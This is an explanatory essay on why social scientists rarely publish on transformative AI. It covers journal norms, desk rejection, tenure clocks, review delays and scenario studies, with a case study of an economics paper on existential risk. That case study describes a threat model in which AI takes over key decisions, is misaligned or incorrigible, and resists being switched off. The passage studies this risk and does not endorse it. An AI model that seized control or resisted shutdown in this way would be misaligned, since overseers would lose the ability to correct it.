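# Career and publication barriers for social scientists studying transformative AI

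## Transformative AI and how academic research is rewarded

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Social scientists already have the tools to study how such a change would affect work, economic growth and government. Economists model growth and wages, political scientists study how rulers depend on the people they rule, and sociologists study occupations and class. Yet few of them publish on transformative AI, and little of what they write about it appears in their own disciplines' journals. The usual explanations concern what journal editors accept, how long they take to accept it, and what universities look for when they hire and promote.

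The gap is hard to measure. In *Mapping the AI literature*, a University of Cambridge poster, Poquiz and Hampton (2025) used software to group research on the economics of AI by topic. Uses of AI in human resources made up the largest share of the published studies. The analysis doesn't separate studies by time horizon, so it gives no figure for work on transformative AI, but it does suggest where researchers' attention goes. Most of the other evidence is testimony. In *Economists, mobilize*, the blogger joelbkr compares talking to economists about AI with coming home in March 2020 in gloves and a mask to a family that laughed at him. He writes from the edge of the profession, and says he knows academic economics well enough to speak its language but not well enough to hope for a place in a leading journal.

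Social scientists discuss transformative AI openly. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "grand challenges" for economists, and more than 200 economists signed a public statement on AI in July 2026 (Lichtenberg, *‘We are driving in the fog’*, 2026). A task force of the American Political Science Association has also written a report on AI, and its *Introduction* (2026) lists chapters on topics including democracy, national security and the labour market. But these documents mostly set out questions for other people to study, and refereed articles that work through one of those questions are scarce.

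### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the blog of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), to explain what the organization wanted to work on. He meant it to be more inclusive than "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or "superintelligence", a system far more capable than people. He defined the term by a system's consequences, so a system with odd gaps in its abilities still qualifies if its effects on the world are large enough.

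In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who read the definition underestimated how large a change it describes, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfed everything else on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

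Karnofsky's comparison of transformative AI to the industrial revolution indicates the order of magnitude but leaves the threshold open. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper and one of the few scholarly treatments of the term, lists his own examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs or makes major contributions to science. It then objects that nobody has said what it would take for such advances to cause change "comparable to the industrial revolution". This is a practical problem for social scientists, because the definition contains no growth rate or share of jobs. Anyone who wants to build a model has to pick a concrete version first, for instance that AI does most cognitive work, and colleagues can dispute that choice before they reach the results.

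### Two kinds of question

Social scientists readily recognise *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) as good work. It uses records on 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats to study what happened after a large software company gave its customer-support staff a chat assistant that suggested replies. The company could train only a few people at a time and had bought a limited number of licences, so agents in the same team got the tool in different months. On average, the share of a team's active agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

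Those staggered dates are what make the study work. The authors estimated

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of customer problems that agent $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$, and $AI_{it}$ equals one once that agent has the assistant. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone in a given month, such as tax season. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between agents, $X_{it}$ accounts for time in the job, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. What is left for $\beta$ is the effect of the assistant, provided that agents with and without it would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Economists call a design that isolates the effect of one cause in this way causal identification. The answer was a 15% rise in problems resolved per hour, and about 30% for less skilled and less experienced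 agents. Agents with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on the firm's overall demand for labour, and they wrote that the paper could not shed light on employment or wages in the economy as a whole. They also mentioned, but did not explore, the possibility that firms would respond by seeking more powerful systems that replace their workers altogether.

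*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketches one way that AI capable of doing most cognitive work could affect wages and then political power. If AI mostly replaces labour, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital might approach 100%. Because wealth is already very unequally spread, incomes would become more unequal too. Governments now depend on workers, who can demand a political voice in return. They would come to depend instead on something closer to a natural resource such as oil, and in some countries that live off a natural resource, a small elite keeps the proceeds. Democratic institutions might weaken as a result.

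Each link in that chain has a literature, in growth theory, public finance and the study of how democracies decay. Existing research also applies to narrower problems. Contract theorists study how a principal, such as an employer, should pay an agent whose actions are hard to observe. The guide cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that a simple linear contract is best when the principal does not know what actions are available to the agent. The proof assumes that no action can severely harm the principal. That assumption fails when the agent is a powerful AI system, and the best arrangement in that case is an open question of the kind theorists ordinarily work on.

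No firm or country has been through the change, so researchers cannot answer the forward-looking question by comparing groups, as they could in the call centre. They can only write a scenario study, which describes a possible future, states assumptions about it, and works out what would follow if it came about, without claiming that it will. Evidence like the 15% can inform the assumptions, but it comes from an assistant whose suggestions a human agent was free to ignore. The guide suggests that extreme cases, such as an existential catastrophe in a microeconomic model, "might be difficult to publish" because economists like to study trade-offs, but it offers this as a guess and cites no rejected papers.

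### From working paper to tenure

Economists usually make an article public as a working paper long before a journal accepts it. A working paper is a finished draft circulated before peer review, often in a numbered series, and is called a preprint when posted on a public server. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond released their call-centre study in 2023 as working paper 31161 of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025. Economists could read the main result about two years before the journal published it, though the reported productivity gain changed from nearly 14% to 15% in between.

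Work on transformative AI does reach the draft stage. In May 2025, RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a mailing that alerts economists to new drafts, listed 23 papers. The first was a study of existential risk and growth by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, and the second was a field experiment on AI and teamwork.

The author next submits the paper to one journal at a time. The *American Economic Review* is one of the "top five", the economics journals that count most in hiring and promotion, and its *Submission Guidelines* exclude papers under consideration elsewhere. The author pays a submission fee, which is $200 or $300 in high-income countries. A coeditor then reads the paper and may return it without sending it to referees, which academics call a desk rejection. Under the journal's *Editorial Policy*, the coeditor considers the paper's chances of meeting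 the journal's standard, the breadth of its topic, and its interest to the journal's audience. Only the first concerns the paper's quality, and a coeditor can judge the other two from the abstract.

Desk rejection is common. The World Bank's *The State of Development Journals 2026*, David McKenzie's annual compilation of journal statistics, reports that the *American Economic Review* desk-rejected 34% of the 2,114 submissions it received in 2025. The average desk rejection rate across twelve development economics journals was 74%.

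Papers that are not rejected outright go to referees, other researchers who write confidential reports. At the *American Economic Review*, referees have traditionally known the author's name, but the author has not known theirs. The American Economic Association, which owns the journal, is now running a three-year randomised trial of hiding the author's name too, although a referee can often find the name by searching for the paper's title if it has circulated as a working paper. In McKenzie's development journals, a first decision on a refereed paper takes two to five months on average. The coeditor may reject the paper or invite the authors to revise and resubmit. At the *American Economic Review*, a second coeditor gives an opinion before the first such invitation. Revision can require new analyses and another round with the referees. If the coeditor then conditionally accepts the paper,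 a data editor checks that the data and code meet the association's rules.

If a journal rejects the paper, the author submits it to another and the process starts again. The *American Economic Review* does not reconsider papers it has rejected. It published 115 articles in 2025, about one for every eighteen submissions it received that year.

Publication matters so much to authors because universities use it to decide tenure. A junior professor on the tenure track has a fixed number of years, the tenure clock, before the university decides on a permanent post, typically six or seven in the United States. Those who miss tenure generally have to leave. The committee judges what the candidate has published by then, and it gives less weight to a paper still with referees than to one in print. Widely read papers are also not always the ones that top journals publish. The Philadelphia Fed's *Words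 of Economics*, a study of the phrases economists have used since 1985, found that papers with "cutting-edge" language tend to collect more citations but are less likely to appear in top journals. That pattern is across all of economics and may not hold for AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a new topic will bring both citations and top-journal publications.

### What each discipline counts

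Economists are judged mainly by the articles they publish. Galofré-Vilà examined everything the top five economics journals published from 2000 to 2024 and found that the share of theoretical work had declined, while empirical fields such as labour and development economics had grown. Most scenario studies of transformative AI are theoretical, so they belong to the category whose share has declined.

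Political scientists write both articles and books, but the balance is moving towards articles. Yanus and Ardoin (2025), in *From Bookworm to Browser*, coded 50,453 references in leading political science journals and found that books fell from 52% of references in 1990 to 28% in 2024, while journal articles rose from about 40% to 65%. Citations are only a rough guide to what departments reward, but Yanus and Ardoin expect the shift to affect tenure and promotion. Articles can also be published faster. The *American Political Science Review* can review a manuscript and publish it online in as little as three months, while a book takes one and a half to three years. But a book has room for a long argument that joins economics, history and politics, which is roughly what a study of transformative AI requires. In sociology, some departments expect a book for tenure and others expect a run of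 articles.

Computer scientists send their best papers to annual conferences with fixed deadlines, where referees review them in a few months. Acceptance at a leading conference helps a researcher's career much as publication in a top journal does in other fields. If an economist publishes at one of these conferences, colleagues may not know how to value the paper.

Much of the writing on the forward-looking question comes from outside these disciplines. The AI safety research community is a loose network of computer scientists, philosophers and others who study how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and Coefficient Giving is among their main funders. They tend to publish online first, on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum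 or on the preprint server arXiv, and to seek peer review later or not at all. The guide for economists is typical. It describes itself as a living document, gives an email address for potential collaborators, and says its authors would be surprised not to change any of their views within months or years. Economists sometimes draw on this literature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Alignment Forum posts alongside articles from economics journals.

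### The proposed obstacles and a rival explanation

Some people think the academic system keeps social scientists away from transformative AI, and they point to several obstacles. Scenario studies may not meet referees' methodological standards, especially for causal identification. Peer review may take so long that the technology has changed by the time an article is published. Researchers on the tenure track may find the topic too risky or worry about what colleagues will think. Those who write for the AI safety community may find their readers on forums where posts earn no academic credit.

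The rival explanation is that many social scientists may simply doubt that transformative AI is coming, or that it will come soon enough to be worth their time. Muehlhauser's employer claimed only that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and he himself called that view "very contentious". An economist who puts the chance at one in a thousand has good reason to study something else, even if journals would readily accept papers on the topic and publish them quickly.

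If career and publication barriers are the main thing keeping social scientists from studying transformative AI, new outlets, grants and posts should bring in people who already take the idea seriously. If the main reason is doubt about the idea itself, these measures should change little until opinions change. The two explanations are hard to separate because in a discipline where most people doubt the premise, most referees will doubt it too.

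## Disciplinary standards and scenario studies

Economics offers editors few categories in which to place a scenario study. In *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, the economists Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy (2022) argue that this narrowness keeps economists from studying the distant future even when they think it matters. They wrote the essay for a volume on longtermism, the view that decisions should give prominent consideration to their effects on the very long-term future. AI is one of the three subjects on which they test their argument.

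### Norms of typology, exclusion and omission

Noy and Noy call the rules about which kinds of paper exist "norms of typology." They say almost every economics paper is a work of theory, an estimate of a causal effect, or a structural model.

A theory paper introduces a mechanism or framework and proves mathematically what follows from it, as generally as possible. "The Market for 'Lemons'," a famous example, shows how a market can unravel when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of goods. The demand for generality is a problem for researchers interested in AI policy. A model of how China regulates AI research would apply to only one country, so theorists have little reason to write it.

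An empirical paper estimates the effect of one thing on another, as the call-centre study did. Journals often judge such papers more by how cleanly the design isolates the cause than by how important the question is. For any given outcome, economists write hundreds of papers on whether a particular factor affects it but very few on which factors explain most of the variation. They also have little interest in forecasting important trends from data. Most large datasets begin in the 1980s or 1990s and cover mainly rich countries, so economists can study only a short stretch of the past this way.

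In a structural paper, the author models a particular market or economy, fills in the parameters from data or earlier studies, and uses the model to work out what would happen under a different policy. This is the accepted type of paper closest to a scenario study, and Noy and Noy think referees are more permissive about the evidence in it. But the author still has to assume functional forms and usually takes the parameters from the past.

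Disciplinary norms allow economists to use interviews, case studies and focus groups to motivate a model or help interpret a result, but not as the basis of a publishable paper. The same is true of structured surveys of expert opinion. This rules out much of the evidence available for studying transformative AI, because evidence about the future consists largely of what informed people expect. Economists are also reluctant to make their own value judgements. For instance, they prefer to infer how much weight the future deserves from the returns on financial assets, which is little help in valuing human survival.

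Norms of omission cover work that economists are allowed to do but gain little from doing. Noy and Noy's examples include books, new datasets, articles in other disciplines' journals and highly speculative research. An economist who needs publications in the top five journals will spend their time on other work.

Suppose, to take one of Noy and Noy's examples, that an economist wants to know which institutions would best protect people's welfare if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly and no catastrophe followed. The paper would probably need some theory, some recent data on AI and some expert forecasts. A referee who works on theory would find the assumptions too particular and the result not general enough. A referee who does empirical work would look for a causal effect and find none. The paper's premise depends on the forecasts, but economists exclude them as evidence.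 The sensible career move is to turn the project into a theoretical paper on unemployment during gradual automation, which could be a good paper but would answer a different question.

Climate economics is a useful comparison, because there economists have published on the next hundred years for decades. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, the link from climate to the economy is

$$D = \alpha\,\Delta T^2$$

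where $D$ is the share of world output lost, $\Delta T$ is warming since preindustrial times in degrees Celsius, and $\alpha$ is 0.00236. Three degrees of warming then costs about 2.1% of output, and six degrees about 8.5%. Noy and Noy treat this equation as a symptom. A single number stands in for everything that climate does to the economy, with no uncertainty about its size and no room for catastrophe.

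They have a point about the equation, but the example also weakens the strong version of their thesis. Nordhaus won a Nobel Prize for this work, so economists can reward research on a future nobody has seen. One likely reason is that climate scientists' models supplied the warming scenario, so economists could concentrate on its costs. Nobody supplies an equivalent for AI, so an economist who writes about it has to defend the premise as well as the analysis.

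Noy and Noy's direct evidence on AI is the publication record up to 2022, when speculative papers by several prominent economists existed only as working papers or book chapters. Journals may have rejected these papers, or the economists may never have submitted them, and Noy and Noy cite no rejected manuscripts. A few leading journals have since published work of this kind. The essay is better read as an account of the pressures on authors, by two people who know them well, than as a measurement of how much those pressures matter.

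### Hardness bias

Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economics rewards "hard" research, which is mathematical, quantitative and precise, and penalises "soft" research. As a result, he argues, economists ignore important problems that are difficult to study with hard methods. Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics, gives several reasons for this "hardness bias", an excessive preference for hardness over importance. Economists are proud of being more rigorous than other social scientists. Difficult methods let them show their ability when they come up for promotion. People who enjoy such methods are also more likely to become economists.

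Noy and Noy attribute all the norms they describe to hardness bias. In their view, each accepted type of paper is the hardest available version of theory or applied work, and economists exclude interviews and avoid other disciplines because they see both as soft. Noy and Noy date the norms to the last 30 to 50 years and say that earlier economists were much freer in their methods.

They also describe how the bias leads economists to disregard findings that don't meet the accepted standard for causal inference. A Bayesian, who revises a probability a little with each new piece of information, would still take those findings into account. Where good evidence is scarce, as it is for most questions about transformative AI, a rough correlation or an informed opinion can shift a reasonable person's view quite a lot. Disregarding weak evidence therefore does more harm here than in, say, the study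 of minimum wages.

Most economists would like research to put more weight on the importance of a question, even at the expense of clean causal identification. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) report a 2020 survey of economists who had recently published in any of 400 journals. They invited 53,779 economists, used the answers of 7,794, and weighted those answers so that the sample resembled the profession. About half of the respondents answered questions on what research should aim for. When asked to trade off importance against identification, 56% wanted more weight on importance than it gets now, 26% wanted more weight on identification, and 18% thought the balance was about right. Editors seem to hold similar views, as 54% of board members at 50 leading journals wanted more weight on importance.

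In early 2022 Andre and Falk asked another 1,136 economists to guess what their colleagues had answered. On average they guessed that 32% wanted more weight on importance, when 56% did. Of those who do empirical work, 62% said they found papers that put causal identification first easier to publish well. The discipline may therefore be stuck in a "bad equilibrium", in which economists write and approve papers to suit tastes that most of their colleagues don't have. Andre and Falk also mention that editors may mind publishing a bad paper more than missing a good one. Such editors would reject work whose quality is hard to assess, even if they wanted more of it.

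The survey shows that economists are dissatisfied with the present standards, but it gives little reason to think that a majority would welcome scenario studies, which rely on speculative models of a future economy. It measures what economists believe about publishing, and Andre and Falk point out that nobody has an objective measure of the incentives. Only about 15% of the invited authors took part. None of the questions on research aims concerned AI, and someone who wants more important questions may be thinking of inequality or climate change. Two other answers suggest a preference for different kinds of work. When respondents compared pure theory with theory tied to observed phenomena, 61% wanted more of the latter. Only 22% wanted theorists to put more emphasis on predicting outcomes, while 47% wanted more emphasis on explaining them.

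### Temporal validity

A paper can meet all these standards without addressing whether the effects it measures will carry over to the future, which is what a reader interested in the future most needs to know. *Sci-fi economics*, a 2024 essay, uses the term "temporal validity" for the usually unstated assumption that they will. For example, a student who chooses engineering because studies find that engineering graduates have earned well is assuming that the labour market will keep rewarding engineers. That assumption is often reasonable, but it becomes less so as the pace of change increases.

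The call-centre study makes the problem concrete. To apply its estimate of $\beta$, the assistant's effect on problems resolved per hour, to a later year, one has to assume that

$$\beta_{\text{later}} = \beta_{2020\text{–}21}$$

*Sci-fi economics* gives several reasons to doubt this. By 2024 the best language models were already far better than the one in the study. Companies seemed more likely to fully automate customer service than to keep assisting the people who do it. Whether AI helps skilled or unskilled workers more also depends almost entirely on the setting. If companies do automate the work, $\beta$ would become impossible to measure rather than just change in value, because it describes the output of human agents and there would be none left.

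None of this counts against the study, which claimed no more than it showed. The essay predicted that a top journal would probably publish it, and one did. But economists and policymakers who use the result to argue about the future must supply the missing assumption themselves, and no referee has examined it. A scenario study states the same kind of assumption explicitly, so referees can challenge it. This may be the best argument for scenario studies, because any decision about the future rests on such assumptions, and current standards mostly keep them out of the journals.

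The essay proposes that economists use their existing tools to study settings that don't exist yet. For example, a government that wants people to buy electric cars can subsidise buyers, charging stations or domestic manufacturers. To choose among these, it needs a model of a car market that nobody has observed. The AI example the essay recommends most is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, though it disagrees with the paper's conclusions. Acemoglu states which tasks he expects AI to affect and by how much, so his critics know what to dispute. He also estimates productivity growth over ten years, which they can later compare with what happened. But his paper covers a short period and a modest change. Task-level data that would constrain a model in which AI does nearly everything is much harder to find.

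### The case for the standards

The norms also protect readers from authors who can get any result they like by choosing their assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner's paper on existential risk and growth, contains an example. Growth theorists often describe how easily machines can replace workers with a single number, the elasticity of substitution. If it lies between zero and one, machines and workers complement each other, and the economy cannot keep growing in the long run unless technology makes labour more productive. If it exceeds some threshold above one, accumulating machines is enough to sustain growth. Historical estimates can't show which case will hold after AI learns to do all cognitive work, because such AI would change the elasticity. A theorist can therefore get ordinary growth or an explosion by choosing a number, and a referee who checks all the algebra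 still won't know which result to believe.

Long-range forecasters also have a poor record, and some of their worst misses concern AI. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon had trained as a political scientist, helped to found the field of AI and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, so ignorance of the relevant disciplines is unlikely to explain the mistake.

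John Maynard Keynes did better than Simon in one respect. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise between four and eight times in a century, which was about right. He also expected people to work around fifteen hours a week as a result, and they don't. This mistake should worry people who write scenario studies more than Simon's, because their whole job is to work out what follows from a premise, and Keynes got that wrong even though his premise was roughly right.

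For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over many years. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts.

An author can reply that a scenario study makes no forecast and can be correct even if its scenario never happens. This is a sound reply, but it doesn't help an editor much. There are far more possible futures than a journal has pages for, so the editor needs a reason to prefer a paper on one future over a paper on another. That reason will nearly always include a guess about how likely each future is, which means someone at the journal has to make a forecast even if the author doesn't.

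### Scenarios in political science

Political scientists have had a worked-out case for scenarios since at least 2000, when Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber published *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems*. They argued that international relations scholars had been wrong to copy physics in seeking predictive theories, and that evolutionary biology was a better model. Biologists can explain how a species came about without being able to predict which species will come next, because chance plays a large part and the environment keeps changing. Politics is also hard to predict because people learn, and may change their behaviour in response to a prediction.

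They proposed tracking events forwards instead of predicting them. The analyst starts by separating what is more or less settled, such as how many adults a country will have in ten years, from the uncertainties that matter most. The analyst then writes several stories of the future, each resolving those uncertainties differently. Each story must be consistent with itself and with what is known about politics. Finally, the analyst works out which early signs would show that one story rather than another was coming true, watches for them, and revises the stories.

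This partly answers the complaint that nobody can test a scenario, because early signs should appear sooner than an outcome that may be decades away. For example, one argument is that AI could weaken democracy by making governments less dependent on workers. If it is right, labour's share of national income should fall well before any elections disappear. A political scientist could publish this prediction and check it every year. A falling labour share would not prove the rest of the argument, since it can have other causes.

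The method has nevertheless stayed marginal. Naazneen Barma, Brent Durbin, Eric Lorber and Rachel Whitlark returned to it in *"Imagine a World in Which"* (2016) and found that scholars of international relations rarely use it. They describe scenarios as counterfactuals about the future, comparable to a historian's questions about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. They recommend scenarios for finding hypotheses, studying subjects with little data, and teaching.

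Part of the reason may be that most uses of scenarios come at the start of research. A political scientist can use a scenario to find a good question, answer it with a conventional study, and leave the scenario out of the article. Standards of inference have also tightened. *Designing Social Inquiry*, the 1994 methods textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, taught a generation of students to judge a theory by its observable implications, and many political scientists have since adopted causal identification from economics. A scenario with well-chosen early signs could in time meet the textbook's standard, but it can't provide an identified causal effect.

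### Sociology and other people's futures

Sociologists publish a great deal about the future, but they mostly study other people's ideas of it. Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors and firms often cannot calculate what will happen, so they act on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they treat as if they were true. In *Measuring Futures in Action* (2014), Ann Mische studied documents from the debates around Rio+20, a United Nations conference on sustainable development. She looked at their grammar, for example whether the writers said what will, must or could happen.

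The main idea of a related field, the sociology of expectations, is that promises about a new technology affect what becomes of it. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, sets out this idea. Promises bring in money and researchers, and a firm that has made one in public comes under pressure to keep it.

This work meets the discipline's standards because its evidence already exists. Another sociologist can read the same business plan or interview transcript and disagree. Many sociologists of science also try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so they never have to say whether a promise will come true. A sociologist who makes a forecast gives up both advantages, because nobody can inspect the events it describes and the sociologist is now also making promises or warnings about the technology.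 A study of why engineers at AI companies expect transformative AI within a few years would be ordinary sociology, and much easier to publish than a study of what would happen to social class if the engineers were right.

Sociologists used to be more tolerant of forecasts. Daniel Bell subtitled his 1973 book *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* "A Venture in Social Forecasting", and in the 1960s he chaired the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' commission on the year 2000. The present reluctance to forecast is therefore a convention rather than a requirement of sociology, and it could change again.

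Some critics go further and argue that scenarios of artificial general intelligence do harm by amplifying AI companies' hype. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and turns them into warnings. On this view, a scholar who writes about mass unemployment or extinction has already accepted that the product will do what the company promises, and has given that promise some academic authority. This could matter in practice because, as research in the sociology of expectations suggests, a frightening expectation can attract investment just as a hopeful one can.

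The charge of hype partly applies to *The Economics of p(doom)*, because its table of expert estimates includes the heads of two AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. But Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner might prefer to do without the technology altogether, which is hard to describe as advertising. The charge also concerns the effects of publishing a scenario, which have no bearing on whether its premise is true. A referee who dismisses the premise as hype is forecasting that the technology will fall well short of what the companies say, and that forecast needs an argument as much as the author's does.

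### Eight rejections of one paper

The submission history of *The Economics of p(doom)* shows how journals apply these standards. In the paper, Growiec, a growth theorist in Warsaw, and Prettner, an economist in Vienna, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

They describe the danger as a series of branches. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$. It takes over the most important decisions with probability $p_2$. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing, with probability $p_3$. If it starts out aligned, it may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change or its goals turn out to be mistaken, and this has probability $p_4$. The probability of catastrophe is then

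$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4 \,\right]$$

With every probability at one half, this comes to about 19%: 12.5% from AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25% from AI that starts out aligned but cannot be corrected. To value the outcomes, the planner maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C(t))\, M(t)\, dt$$

where $u(C(t))$ is the benefit people get from consumption at time $t$, $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and $M(t)$ is the probability that humanity has survived until then. Extinction removes all later benefits. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be brought to zero. The gamble becomes worth taking only if the benefit from extra consumption can grow without limit.

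In Noy and Noy's terms this is a theory paper, and its mathematics is rigorous. Yet by Growiec's account, journals desk-rejected it seven times, and the first journal to send it to referees also rejected it. He says conference and seminar audiences had received it warmly. This account comes from only one of the paper's two authors, and he admits he was frustrated. He reports only what he took to be the referees' main points and names only one of the journals.

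That journal was *Futures*, which publishes interdisciplinary work on the study of the future. Its editors replied that the results might be of interest but the topic was outside the journal's scope. Hardness bias among economists can't explain this reply, since *Futures* is not an economics journal.

Seven desk rejections are also less remarkable than they sound. If each journal independently desk-rejected papers at 74%, the average for McKenzie's development journals, a paper would be rejected seven times in a row about 12% of the time. At the *American Economic Review*'s rate of 34%, the chance would be about one in 1,900. Without the names of the other journals, we can't tell which figure is closer, so the number of rejections is weak evidence of how editors regard the topic.

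Both referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no factual support. This is a clear case of a norm of exclusion, and Growiec's answer to it is partly right, because nobody can have data on how often humanity loses control of a superhuman AI, and the model is meant to hold across a wide range of probabilities. But the paper also concludes that the world currently spends far too little on AI safety, a claim about the actual world. The estimates in the table run from below 0.01% to above 95% and come from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Also, a planner's willingness to pay to remove a risk does not show that money can remove it. The objection seems unfair to the model but reasonable as a response to the policy conclusion.

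One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract and wanted technical or institutional steps for putting them into practice. Corrigibility is an AI system's capacity to have its goals corrected, and $p_4$ concerns its possible absence. The objection most closely matches a norm of typology, since the referee was asking a theory paper for the results of an applied one. It was unfair to demand a working solution, because researchers have yet to find one. A better, related objection is that the model treats an AI as either aligned or misaligned, with no category for a system whose goals are mostly right. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that humanity doesn't know its own goals exactly, which makes a yes-or-no definition hard to apply.

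The referees also thought it too absolute to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. This is an ordinary objection to a theory paper, and the assumption deserved questioning. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be permanent because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones, and because an AI in control would resist being switched off. They may be right, but $p(\text{doom})$ depends heavily on this assumption. If people could regain control in time with probability $r$, $p(\text{doom})$ would be multiplied by $1-r$. If $r$ is one half, the 19% above falls to about 9%. The planner would still pay a great deal to avoid a risk of that size, so Growiec and Prettner could have granted the point without losing their main result.

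Only the complaint about subjective probabilities, then, clearly fits the pattern that Noy and Noy describe. Growiec suspects, without direct evidence, that the idea of extinction itself puts editors off. He also makes a simpler complaint about publishing on transformative AI in general, which is that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, editors prefer to play it safe, and incremental changes to established models are much easier to publish. Most of Andre and Falk's respondents said something similar about incremental and disruptive papers, and the complaint would apply to new ideas on any subject.

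Growiec's list of publications shows the paper as published open access in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026), a peer-reviewed journal outside the top five. The authors posted the replication files in May 2026, a little over a year after they first circulated the draft, and they thank two anonymous reviewers for their suggestions.

The wording softened between versions. The abstract of the April 2025 version called current efforts on AI safety "vastly insufficient", while the 2026 abstract calls them "insufficient". The 2026 version also labels its values for $p_1$ to $p_4$ as illustrations only and offers no prediction of the true probability of catastrophe, although it still refers to "alarming underinvestment". It is unclear how much of this the referees asked for. Growiec had already published a journal article on the subject, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), which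 takes an economic perspective and appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal published in Vilnius.

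## Journal delay and the pace of AI

*Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson 2024) found that articles published in leading economics journals in 2012 and 2013 had taken an average of about 25 months to go from submission to acceptance. Such a delay is a bigger problem for a paper about a particular AI system than for papers on most other subjects, because few people may still use the system by the time the journal accepts the paper.

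Hadavand and colleagues asked the editors of the top five journals for the full history of every article from those two years. Three agreed, providing histories for 241 articles. To compare disciplines, they added two journals that print submission and acceptance dates with each article, one of which is also in the top five. This brought the economics sample to 535 articles. The average wait was 13 months at the *American Political Science Review* and two leading psychology journals, and six months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

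The economics average for 2020 was slightly higher, at 26 months, and the slowest tenth of articles took 50 months or more, although one editor said that the journal was no longer slow. An economics article with a typical wait that year would have been slower than about 85% of the articles in the political science and psychology journals. All these figures cover only accepted papers and count from submission to the journal that accepted them, so they exclude any time spent at journals that rejected the paper.

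### Who takes the time, and whether it helps

At the three journals with full histories, papers spent an average of about 12 months with their authors for revision and about 10 with editors and referees. Nearly three quarters of the articles went through at least two revisions. More than half of the authors took over six months to return the first revision, and a quarter took over a year.

Authors also explain much of the gap between quick papers and slow ones. They spent 10 months on revisions for papers in the middle of the range and 26 months for the slowest tenth, while the journals' time rose only from 10 months to 18. Hadavand and colleagues write that authors account for over half of the variation at each journal, but their table shows this for only two of the three. At the third, authors account for 26% of the variation and the journal for 45%.

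They used later citations to test whether the wait improves papers. Articles that went through a second revision were cited more than those accepted after one, though the difference isn't quite statistically significant once they adjust for differences between journals. Among articles with the same number of revisions, extra months with editors and referees made no visible difference to citations, and articles whose authors took longer over revisions were cited less.

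In the World Bank's *The long slog of publishing in economics*, Berk Özler recalls receiving a ten-page referee report that grew past thirty pages once the response was added, and he mentions authors who collected new data because an editor asked for it. He objects that the study's findings are only correlations, which seems right. A paper that starts with serious problems will take longer to fix and may attract fewer citations, even if every month of work makes it better. The study therefore gives no strong reason to think that slow revision is productive, but it can't show what would happen if journals cut the time.

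### Political science and sociology

Political scientists hear back from journals quickly. Berinsky and Reiter (2025), in *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*, put the average time to a first decision at the *American Journal of Political Science* at 29 days for the first eight months of 2025. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out papers still under review, but the average for all of 2024 was only 35 days, down from 130 in 2007. Comparative Politics' *Review Data* (2026) gives an average of 23 days for 2025, or 67 days for papers that went to outside referees.

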